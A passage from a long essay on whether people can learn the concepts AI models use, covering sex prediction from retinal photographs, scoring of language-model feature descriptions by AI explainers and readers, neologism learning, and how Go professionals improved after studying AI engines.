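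| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Pairs are easier than single photographs because people can compare them. If the evidence follows a bell curve for each sex, as is usually assumed, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, still well above the 54% in Dieck and colleagues' quiz. Delavari and colleagues taught several differences rather than one and had checked them on new photographs, which may explain the better result.

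It is less clear why people scored higher during practice than afterwards. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have forgotten some of what they had learned after the feedback stopped.

People with the same accuracy have a higher recovered share when they are compared with a weaker network. An AUC is already a score on pairs, so it can be compared directly with people's accuracy here. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.728 on one set of photographs and 0.658 on another. People who score 66% have a recovered share of 0.70 against the higher figure and about 1 against the lower one. The share falls to 0.34 against Poplin and colleagues' network, which had an AUC of 0.97, though on different photographs.

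Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have picked up everything the network had learned, because the two performed about equally well. But a person and a network can be right equally often while making different mistakes, like Ann and Ben in the first section. The team would need to check whether trained people and the network tend to be wrong about the same photographs.

The spread of people's scores is a clue to what they learned. Before training, the standard deviations were 6.5 and 8.0 percentage points in the two groups, where guessing would give 5. Some people were probably following hunches, such as always picking the darker photograph, that happened to help or hurt on these pairs. After training, the standard deviations were 4.0 and 3.7, slightly less than the 4.7 that luck alone would produce at this level of accuracy. So there is no sign that some people learned more than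 others, which is consistent with everyone having picked up the same simple rules. This lack of variation may also be why a separate test of how well people recognize unfamiliar objects didn't predict who improved.

As in the quiz, everyone received both the description and the examples. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one that only reads the presentation and one that only practises. If scores vary as little as they did here, about 16 people per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points.

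### One concept or many weak cues

Someone using only a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, even measured perfectly, would choose correctly in about 58% of pairs. Networks do far better, perhaps because they combine many such cues.

If cues are independent and someone gives each the right weight, the combined difference between the sexes is

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

where each dᵢ is the difference on one cue in standard deviations. The table shows how quickly weak cues add up if every one of them has a difference of 0.25.

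| Number of cues | Combined difference | Correct choices on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.50 | 96% |

Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy. For example, a retina whose vessels have more branches will usually have more branching points too. Delavari and colleagues' five markers would allow about 65% accuracy on pairs if they were independent, but only about 61% if the four that concern vessels amount to one. People scored 66%, so they may have noticed something during practice that the team hadn't measured, or the test pairs may have been easier than the 400 photographs used to check the markers.

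Yamashita's group has direct evidence that weak cues add up in the retina. In a 2020 study, they measured features such as vessel angles, optic disc shape and the colours around the disc. A statistical model combining these measurements identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues then followed 109 children over three years, with 54 measurements per eye (*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, 2023). At age 11.5, only five of the measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and even these overlapped, yet the combined model reached an AUC of 0.731.

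These numbers are rough because the samples were small. At age 9.5 the AUC was 0.461, which is worse than guessing. At age 8.5 it was 0.563, although an earlier analysis of 119 children of the same age gave 0.632. Delavari and colleagues object that the 2020 study tested about 40 measurements without allowing for false positives. This is a good reason to doubt individual features on its list, but less reason to doubt the AUC, because the model used to predict each person's sex was trained only on other people's data.

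If the weak-cue explanation is right, sex in retinal photographs doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Each cue would be an unnamed concept, because it is easy to state once somebody finds it, as "men's eyes have a darker ring around the optic disc" shows. But describing the whole concept would take a list of perhaps a hundred cues with a weight for each, which nobody could apply by eye, so the whole concept wouldn't count as unnamed.

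People might still be able to learn the whole from examples. They identify the sex of a face at a glance, and Yamashita and colleagues compare the retina to a face because both seem to differ between the sexes in several ways at once. But people have seen far more faces than the 50 photographs or pairs that participants practised on in the retinal studies. The ophthalmologists had seen many retinas, usually knowing the patient's sex, and still scored 51.6% before training. So people don't learn this concept without trying to, but nobody in these studies practised for long. A longer attempt could resemble the mammogram training in an earlier section, which used thousands of images and gave feedback on every one.

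Dieck and colleagues suggest that the network uses some features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us". The best evidence for features people can't see comes from Korot and colleagues, who tested their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected, mostly because the main structures of the eye weren't clear enough. It classified 77.0% of them correctly. Korot and colleagues think it picked up subtle variations in brightness that people probably can't distinguish. But they didn't test people on these photographs, some of which may still show a vessel or part of the disc. If people who do well on clear photographs fell to chance on the rejected ones even after long practice, that would be good evidence that part of the concept is inaccessible.

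We can't yet reliably tell how much of the gap between people and the best networks comes from cues that nobody has found, cues that people see poorly and cues that they can't see at all. Ipek Oruç, who led Delavari and colleagues' study, takes the gap as a sign that more differences remain to be discovered, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute. Some probably do, but people might also fall short because they judge the known differences less precisely than software measures them.

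Two networks can also learn the same label from different cues, so there may be no single concept to look for, and a lesson based on one network may not help people predict the other. Dieck and colleagues adjusted the contrast of their photographs before training, which removed most of the colour differences that Yamashita's group had found useful. When they compared networks trained on adjusted photographs with networks trained on unadjusted ones, the predictions overlapped surprisingly little.

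### Race in X-rays

Weak cues might also explain why Gichoya and colleagues couldn't find the feature that lets networks predict patients' race from X-rays. Each candidate they tested, such as body-mass index, predicted race far less accurately than the networks did, as expected if the networks combine many weak cues. The networks also succeeded on heavily filtered images, much as Korot and colleagues' network did on photographs that specialists had rejected.

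The heart MRI study pointed to regions outside the heart without explaining why they mattered, which is roughly the stage Dieck and colleagues had reached when they knew only that the optic disc mattered. The next step would be to look for measurable differences in those regions, check them on new images and teach people the ones that are confirmed. Radiologists' current inability to recognize race is only weak evidence that this would fail, since ophthalmologists were also guessing until somebody told them what to look for.

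## Testing a verbal description with a language model as the reader

Language models can have millions of features, so testing descriptions of them on people is too slow. Researchers instead use language models both to write the descriptions and to read them. One model, the *explainer*, writes a short description of a feature from texts in which the feature is active. Another model, the reader, uses only this description to predict how the feature responds to other texts.

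The features are usually either single neurons or directions found by a *sparse autoencoder*. This is an extra network that approximates a model's activations x at each token (a word or part of a word) as a sum:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b

Each v is one feature's fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active on the token, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero, so typically only a few dozen of the many thousands of features are active on each token. Researchers hope these features are easier to describe than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

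### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced *simulation* to score explanations of neurons. GPT-4 read texts along with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation. Then, using only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

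Simulation is expensive because the reader makes a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed cheaper methods. In *detection*, the reader decides whether a text activates the feature anywhere. In *fuzzing*, the reader decides whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the reader, scoring 100,000 features costs about $600 to $700 by either method and at least $3,600 by simulation.

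For example, EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, describes a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that in the text "We won't stop at the bus stop", the feature's activation is 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other six words. A reader given the description "the word 'stop'" predicts 8 on both. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.65. On detection, the reader correctly judges that the text activates the feature. On fuzzing, it wrongly accepts the highlighting if the second "stop" is the highlighted one.

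Suppose the detection test has ten texts. Three contain "don't stop" and two contain "won't stop", so these five activate the feature. Three others use "stop" in another way, and two don't contain the word.

| Description | Active texts right | Inactive texts right | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 70% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 80% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

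The first description loses points only because three of the inactive texts contain "stop". If the experimenter drew the inactive texts at random, almost none would contain the word, and the first description would also score 100%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A high detection score may therefore mean only that the description gets the general topic right.

### How well descriptions score

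In the early work by Bills and colleagues, the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the same title. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, just over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Some high-scoring explanations were also less accurate than they seemed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron responds to all texts about a concept and to no others, and found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

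Paulo and colleagues had more success with features from sparse autoencoders. The table shows median scores for different writers. Guessing gives about 0.5 on fuzzing and detection, and 0 on simulation.

| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
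| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

A detection score of 0.74 corresponds to a recovered share of 0.48, so a typical description conveys about half of what a perfect one would. The person described only 100 features but scored about as well as the larger models, and better on simulation.

Newer explainers do better on at least one measure, so descriptions had not reached a ceiling on it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts to fit each description and checked whether the texts activated the feature. They compared descriptions from three general-purpose models with those from an explainer they had trained for the purpose.

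| Model whose features they tested | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier layer | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier layer | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier layer | 38% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, later layer | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

So the same feature may look hard to describe with GPT-4o mini but much easier with another explainer. Even the best explainer fails for roughly half or more of the texts in most rows.

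SAEExplainer writes several descriptions of a feature, another model writes texts to fit each one, and training favours the descriptions whose texts activate the feature most. In one case, the default description mentioned web development and programming instructions, and the text written from it didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its files, and the resulting text activated the feature very strongly. A person would also find that description more useful, but training rewards any description that works for a model reader, whether or not people can understand it.

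(Other groups revise descriptions without this kind of training. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that propose an explanation, test it and refine it. Detection and fuzzing are still among the scores they use to rank the results.)

### Teaching a model a new word

The explainers discussed so far infer a feature's meaning mostly from outside evidence. Hewitt and colleagues instead taught a model a word for a concept, then asked it what the concept meant to it. This method, *neologism learning*, applies their argument that people and models need new words to communicate.

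A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They took 700 questions, added "Give me a ~ answer" to each (where ~ is the new word), and paired them with answers that had some property, such as flattering the user. They then trained only the new word's embedding to make the model more likely to give these answers than its usual ones.

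They then asked Gemma what the word meant, which they call *self-verbalization*. The replies might be pure invention, because Gemma had never been given a description of the concept. The researchers also wrote the first words of each reply, such as "Okay, ~ responses are characterized by", which left little chance of an answer like "I don't know".

*Plug-in evaluation* checks for this by replacing the new word in the prompt with its description and measuring whether the model behaves in the same way. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

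gap closed = (result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. Asking for a "statement answer" brought the average down to 7.0, which closed (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 86%, of the gap.

They tried both single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To get the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the replies into one instruction.

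| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, but the scores can hide large differences in meaning. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples. But it asks for replies like a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters, while the training examples came from a model instructed to give a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer. A reader of the description would probably imagine gibberish, not a confident factual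 error. The test didn't detect this difference because it measured how wrong the answers were, not whether they were wrong in the same way.

The long descriptions may also draw on more than Gemma's account of itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the "like" concept, Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" in its replies. If so, Gemini inferred the concept from examples, much as an ordinary explainer does.

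All seven concepts have short English descriptions, so they are good for checking the method but provide little evidence about concepts that are hard to describe. In another experiment from the same work, Gemma learned a word for a harder concept, which covers answers that a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. When asked for such answers after training, Gemma produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can understand the definition, but they probably couldn't pick out such answers by reading them. The new word may partly mean something simpler, such as "short", since 63% of the answers it produced were also short. A self-verbalization of this word would be a better test of the method than one for flattery.

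### Machine-only synonyms

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The response included the synonym "lack" and a nonsensical explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

Hewitt and colleagues took this for a failure until they asked Gemma for a "lack answer" to various questions. Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and then wrote "Repeat." The word "lack" also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they work on models even though their meanings seem unrelated to human readers.

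In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt adds that the trained word and "lack" both produce a terse tone that asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't. So the concept Gemma learned may not have been exactly "single-sentence answers", even though the researchers chose the examples to convey that.

Some of the other synonyms may be left over from the words used to start training. Training has to start from some embedding, and for the seven concepts in the table the researchers used those of "accurate" and "single". The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", while those for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single". "Precise" did cut Gemma's answers from 787 words to 451, but a person asked for a precise answer might also leave out the padding.

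"Lack" is harder to explain away. Asking Gemma for a "record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd noun before "answer" makes it brief. But the claim that "lack" means nothing to people here rests on the researchers' own impression. An easy test would be to show people two answers to the same question and ask which is the "lack answer". If most people chose the terse one, the word would mean something to them too.

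If people did no better than chance, the concept would look tacit with people as readers but unnamed with a model as the reader, because the one-word description works fairly well for the model. People would soon notice the error in this case, since they can also describe the concept as "very short answers". The error is more likely to go unnoticed for a concept whose only successful description is a word like "lack". Checking with a second model isn't reliable either, as the result with Gemini shows.

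### What a low score can mean

Machine-only synonyms are descriptions that score well without helping people. A description can also score badly for reasons unrelated to whether the concept is tacit.

| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explainer | Use a better explainer, or show it different examples | The score rises with a description of the same length |
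| Description too short | Allow the same explainer more words | The score rises with length |
| Feature mixes several concepts | Sort the active texts into groups and describe each one | Each group has a short description that works |
| Feature mainly affects the output | Describe what the feature makes the model write | The new description predicts the effect |
| Poor reader | Give the same description to a better model or a person | The score rises although the text is the same |
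| Tacit concept | Give readers examples instead of a description | Examples work, and good descriptions keep failing |

The choice of examples alone can make a feature seem either easy or nearly impossible to describe. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer model texts from the whole range of activations, and it wrote a vague description involving prepositions, articles and possession, which had a detection accuracy of 54%. When the explainer was given only the texts with the strongest activations, it wrote that the feature was about food, often leftovers, and accuracy rose to 89%. An experimenter who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the concept was tacit.

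The strongest examples don't always lead to the best description, however. For another feature, they led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things, which had a detection score of 74%. Examples from the whole range led to a description that also included cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 93%. The feature seems to mix several concepts, although much of it may be a response to the letters "buff".

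Mixing probably explains much of why neurons score so badly. With the same explainer and reader, the median detection score was 0.53 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 for features from a large sparse autoencoder trained on the model. Bills and colleagues had already seen a similar difference in GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, neurons in one layer had an average simulation score of 0.147, while directions optimized for explainability averaged 0.718. Because English descriptions from the same explainer score so much higher for other directions, neither the explainer nor English can be the main problem.

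The length of the description also matters. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the best single word closed 39% of the gap on average, and the long description closed 83%. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the long descriptions also drew on more questions and a stronger model. A better test would give the same explainer several word limits, say 10, 50 and 250. The test also needs a maximum length, because a long enough description could list hundreds of cases, which would effectively make it an example test.

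A feature may also be hard to describe because the explainer is given the texts that activate it, when its effect on the output is easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it follow no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. In the terms Shanks and St. John used for human learners, a test that covers only the input fails the information criterion.

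Comparing a description's scores on different tests can help show where it falls short. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" plus a remark about tone, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The reader could recognize the right words when they were highlighted, but the description gave too little information about the sentences in which those words activate the feature. Another, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the reader couldn't tell which part of an address would activate the feature. Both descriptions convey something real about their features, although the lower score alone could have made either look worthless.

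The result also depends on which model is the reader. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead of training a new word. On average over five concepts, this closed 46% of the gap with Gemma and 96% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The long descriptions of the same five concepts closed about 87% of the gap with Gemma. This small model therefore did better with descriptions than with examples, which is the opposite of what should happen with a tacit concept.

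### Features that people recognize without a description

To argue that a feature is tacit, an experimenter first needs to show that people can recognize it from examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that a feature is interpretable only if someone can summarize it in words. They used an odd-one-out task to test features of a small language model. In each trial, the participant saw five texts, all with some tokens highlighted, and had to find the one "intruder" that didn't activate the feature.

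Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and got 65% right. Guessing would give 20%, so their recovered share was 0.56. On texts with the strongest activations, they got 78%, a recovered share of 0.73. About a third of the features had accuracy above 80%, and about one in seven fell below 30%.

The experiment didn't test any descriptions, so it can't show that they would fail. The participants were also experts who had designed the task. (Each feature came up in only 10 to 20 trials, so the scores for individual features are rough.)

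The next step is to describe the features that people recognize best and give the descriptions to new readers. Most of these features would probably have good descriptions. If some still didn't, even with better explainers and longer texts, they would be the most promising candidates for tacit concepts in a language model.

Models may be reasonable substitutes for people on the odd-one-out task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy, though people usually found the features easier. But a model that responds to examples as people do might still respond differently to a description, as seems to be the case with "lack".

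### People as readers

Studies more often ask people to judge descriptions than to use them. In Paulo and colleagues' study, people rated on a four-point scale how well descriptions fitted texts. Across 81 features, the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) recruited 42 people online for an odd-one-out task and a rating task. In the rating task, they saw three examples with each summary, so their ratings can't show what the summary would have conveyed alone.

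Descriptions that merely sound right also get high ratings. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that automatically generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. The description about linking verbs sounds sensible, and a reader discovers only by trying to use it how little information it gives about where the feature is active.

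He et al. came closer to a true description test. Three people used descriptions to pick out the texts that activated features, and they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50. Even if guessing would get half right, the recovered share is about 0.75. This is good evidence that people can use many machine-written descriptions, but three people are too few to show how much readers vary.

A larger study could give people and models the same descriptions and texts. It should include inactive texts that resemble the active ones, such as ones that use "stop" in another way. Descriptions that work for models but not for people would be either machine-only or too complicated for people to apply. Interviewing the human readers could help to distinguish the two.

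### What a model can put into words

Self-verbalization assumes that a model can report on the concepts it uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that only a small part of a model's internal activity is available for such reports. The paper mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a method for finding the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to produce particular words.

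Let hₗ,ₜ be the activations at layer l and token t. The lens measures how a small change in them affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′, and averages this over many tokens and a thousand prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,ₜ′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ

Multiplying the result by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to output, rather than what it happens to output in one context. Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* to mean the activations that a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, can produce together.

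In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Before the model answered, they swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item's representation, for example replacing soccer with rugby. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with equal strength, even though the J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

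Some of this difference follows from the method, since the lens selects directions that affect which words the model produces. Still, the small effect of the other 93% of the representation is informative. When the researchers also stopped that 93% from changing the J-space later on, its effect on the answers disappeared.

A model can also use information when the word for it doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense. When the model had to continue the passage, it kept to the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as the model read the same passage. So a concept's absence from the lens at one moment doesn't mean that the model can't report it. The right question may bring the concept into the J-space, much as asking people about letter pairs drew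 out knowledge they hadn't mentioned when asked about a grammar.

A model's ability to report a concept is separate from a person's ability to use the description. Most features of sparse autoencoders lie largely outside the J-space, and many of these handle low-level syntax and bookkeeping. The model may be unable to report such a feature, but another model or a person could still describe it from examples, since people have words for grammar. "Lack" may be the opposite case, a word supplied by a model that works on models but doesn't help people.

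The lens is also least suited to concepts that people have no word for. Its basic version has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can represent an unnamed concept only as a mixture of familiar words, if at all. For example, after Sonnet 4.5 had read just the word "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A person could guess the general idea from these words but might not know where its boundaries lie. To test whether people can identify the boundaries, an experimenter would have to give them the words and ask them to predict which new texts activate the same combination.

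## What Go players took from AI over ten years

In the teaching experiments described so far, people had minutes, hours or a few days to learn a model's concepts. Professional Go players have studied AI programs for about ten years, and public archives hold the moves of their major games. These records don't come from a designed experiment, but they are the best available evidence of what people learn from a model over years.

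In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Professionals used to learn mainly by discussing one another's games. Then, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with moves that broke with established strategy.

### Published games and analysis tools

AlphaGo's published games showed its moves, but not what it would have played in other positions. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, can analyse any position a player enters. It lists candidate moves, estimates the chance of winning after each one and predicts how the game would continue.

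Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to ask which kind of material helped. They had Leela Zero evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they calculated

gap = (chance of winning after Leela Zero's move) − (chance of winning after the player's move)

where Leela Zero estimates both chances. If its own move leads to a 55% chance and the player's to 51%, the gap is 4 points. The average was 3.5 points.

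The gap barely changed in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, and then it shrank markedly. An experimenter who stopped in October 2017 would have seen almost no sign of learning, even though the players were highly motivated experts. Failing to grasp a concept after an hour of study, as the grandmaster did with AlphaZero's chess idea, is therefore very weak evidence that the concept is inaccessible.

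Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But win rates and expected continuations aren't reasons, and Leela Zero gives no explanation in words of why a move is good. Compared with the AI's moves alone, it gives the learner more examples, which she chooses, and feedback on her own moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 70 games AlphaGo played against professionals, with roughly 7,500 moves by AlphaGo. Those few examples weren't enough, but that doesn't show that examples can't be enough.

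Shin and colleagues tested whether players would have improved without Leela Zero, given enough time to digest AlphaGo's games. They looked at players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little access to the new programs. These players' gap stayed roughly flat while other players' gaps shrank. So time alone didn't bring improvement, although the soldiers also got less practice because they could play in at most one tournament a month.

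The timing of the improvement is less clear than it seems. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarizes other research on Go in which the improvement followed the release of a free engine in early 2017. Players' decisions improved by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. If players were already using that engine, they had only about 11 months of learning from AlphaGo's games alone.

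Younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more, and weaker players gained more at the margin (Choi, 2023, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). The summary figures don't show whether older players found the ideas harder or just used the software less.

In the 2021 study, players visibly improved only in their first 50 moves, even after 29 months with Leela Zero. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions are too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to draw general lessons from them. Some of the engine's knowledge of the middle game may be inaccessible to people, but the opening also looked unteachable for 19 months before players improved at it.

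### Better moves and newer moves

In a larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game and used the superhuman program KataGo as the benchmark, which is stronger than human opinion. Their quality score is 100 minus the gap in win rates, so a gap of 4 points gives a score of 96. Quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and rose substantially after 2016 and 2017.

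They also measured how soon each game departed from all earlier games in the database. If a game's first nine moves had been played before in that order but its first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move and the game's novelty score was 60 − 10 = 50. This score tends to fall over the years because a growing archive leaves fewer early sequences untried, but it jumped after superhuman AI arrived.

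The coefficients from their statistical model give the average quality of novel and other moves, in percentage points relative to other moves before AI:

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as other moves, but remained about 0.1 points worse. Novelty was no longer much of a disadvantage, but it wasn't an advantage in itself. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better decisions. If engines gave players good new moves, novelty and quality would rise together without either causing the other.

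### Copied moves and learned concepts

A player will agree with the engine more often than before whether she has learned a model concept or copied a move. But she can apply a learned concept to positions she has never seen, while she can repeat a copied move only where she remembers it.

In an extreme case, a 13-year-old professional later admitted to secretly using an AI program during an online tournament match in September 2020. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) report in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her 51 others. This measure can therefore improve greatly even if the player has learned nothing.

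Cheating can't plausibly explain an improvement across the whole profession that began years earlier, but memorization might. The 2023 study tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of players' moves were the ones KataGo would have chosen. Quality rose among the other 60% too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, players' replies were better than before.
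- Adding 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorization can't be the whole explanation. These tests make it unlikely that players were just reciting whole openings, but they could have memorized parts of openings, such as joseki, the standard sequences for the corners of the board that Go players learn. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that its successor AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the human joseki, then replaced some with its own, which professionals now study.

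Suppose a player memorizes 20 of these sequences and uses one in each corner. They can combine in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways, so nearly every full board will be new to her, but these boards aren't true held-out cases because she has seen each corner before. She can also memorize the engine's replies to common mistakes. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be KataGo's second choice or another engine's first.

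There is evidence that professionals copy AI moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people copy AI solutions and pass them on. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) links AI to reduced diversity in play. But play would also become less diverse if players had all learned the same concept.

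Professionals copied moves long before they had engines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 the celebrated player Go Seigen singled it out as poor, and it soon vanished from professional games. Players could have dropped it on his authority without understanding what was wrong with it, just as they could now drop a move because an engine shows a low win rate for it.

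Beheim also doubts that AI revolutionized the opening. In 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, he found only a modest, short-lived disruption in the distribution of opening moves. His main measures use the first two moves of each game, though, and players could keep those and still change most of what follows. The other studies covered many more moves.

AlphaGo's move 37 shows that players may need to learn very little to change how they play. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press on it. Silver says that players learn from a young age to play this only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and that the idea is now part of Go knowledge. "You can play a shoulder hit on the fifth line" is a short description, so in that sense the concept was merely unnamed. But the description doesn't explain when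 the move is good, which AlphaGo had to judge.

### A change that began before AlphaGo

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change in how professionals handle the whole board. They measured *tension*, meaning how strongly the outcomes in different parts of the board depend on one another.

They first have KataGo estimate who will end up controlling each point. They then divide the board into groups of stones and contested zones, place a stone on a random empty point and see how the estimates change. After repeating this several times, they calculate the strength of the link between two items i and j as

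w = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between the items, and L sets how quickly links weaken with distance. Each Δ is the change in expected control of an item. The E's are weights that depend on how many empty points a group touches and how large a zone is. Two nearby items have a strong link if control of both consistently shifts when the same stone appears.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links, which grows when many groups depend on one another at once. For example, ten separate pairs of groups, each pair joined by a link of strength 1, have a tension of 1, the same as a single pair. Four groups all linked to one another at strength 1 have a tension of 3. Tension therefore distinguishes many independent fights from a few that a player has to consider together.

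The team added up the average tension over the first 200 moves in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. The total was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Simply comparing games from before and after AlphaGo would make AlphaGo look responsible for a rise that had already begun.

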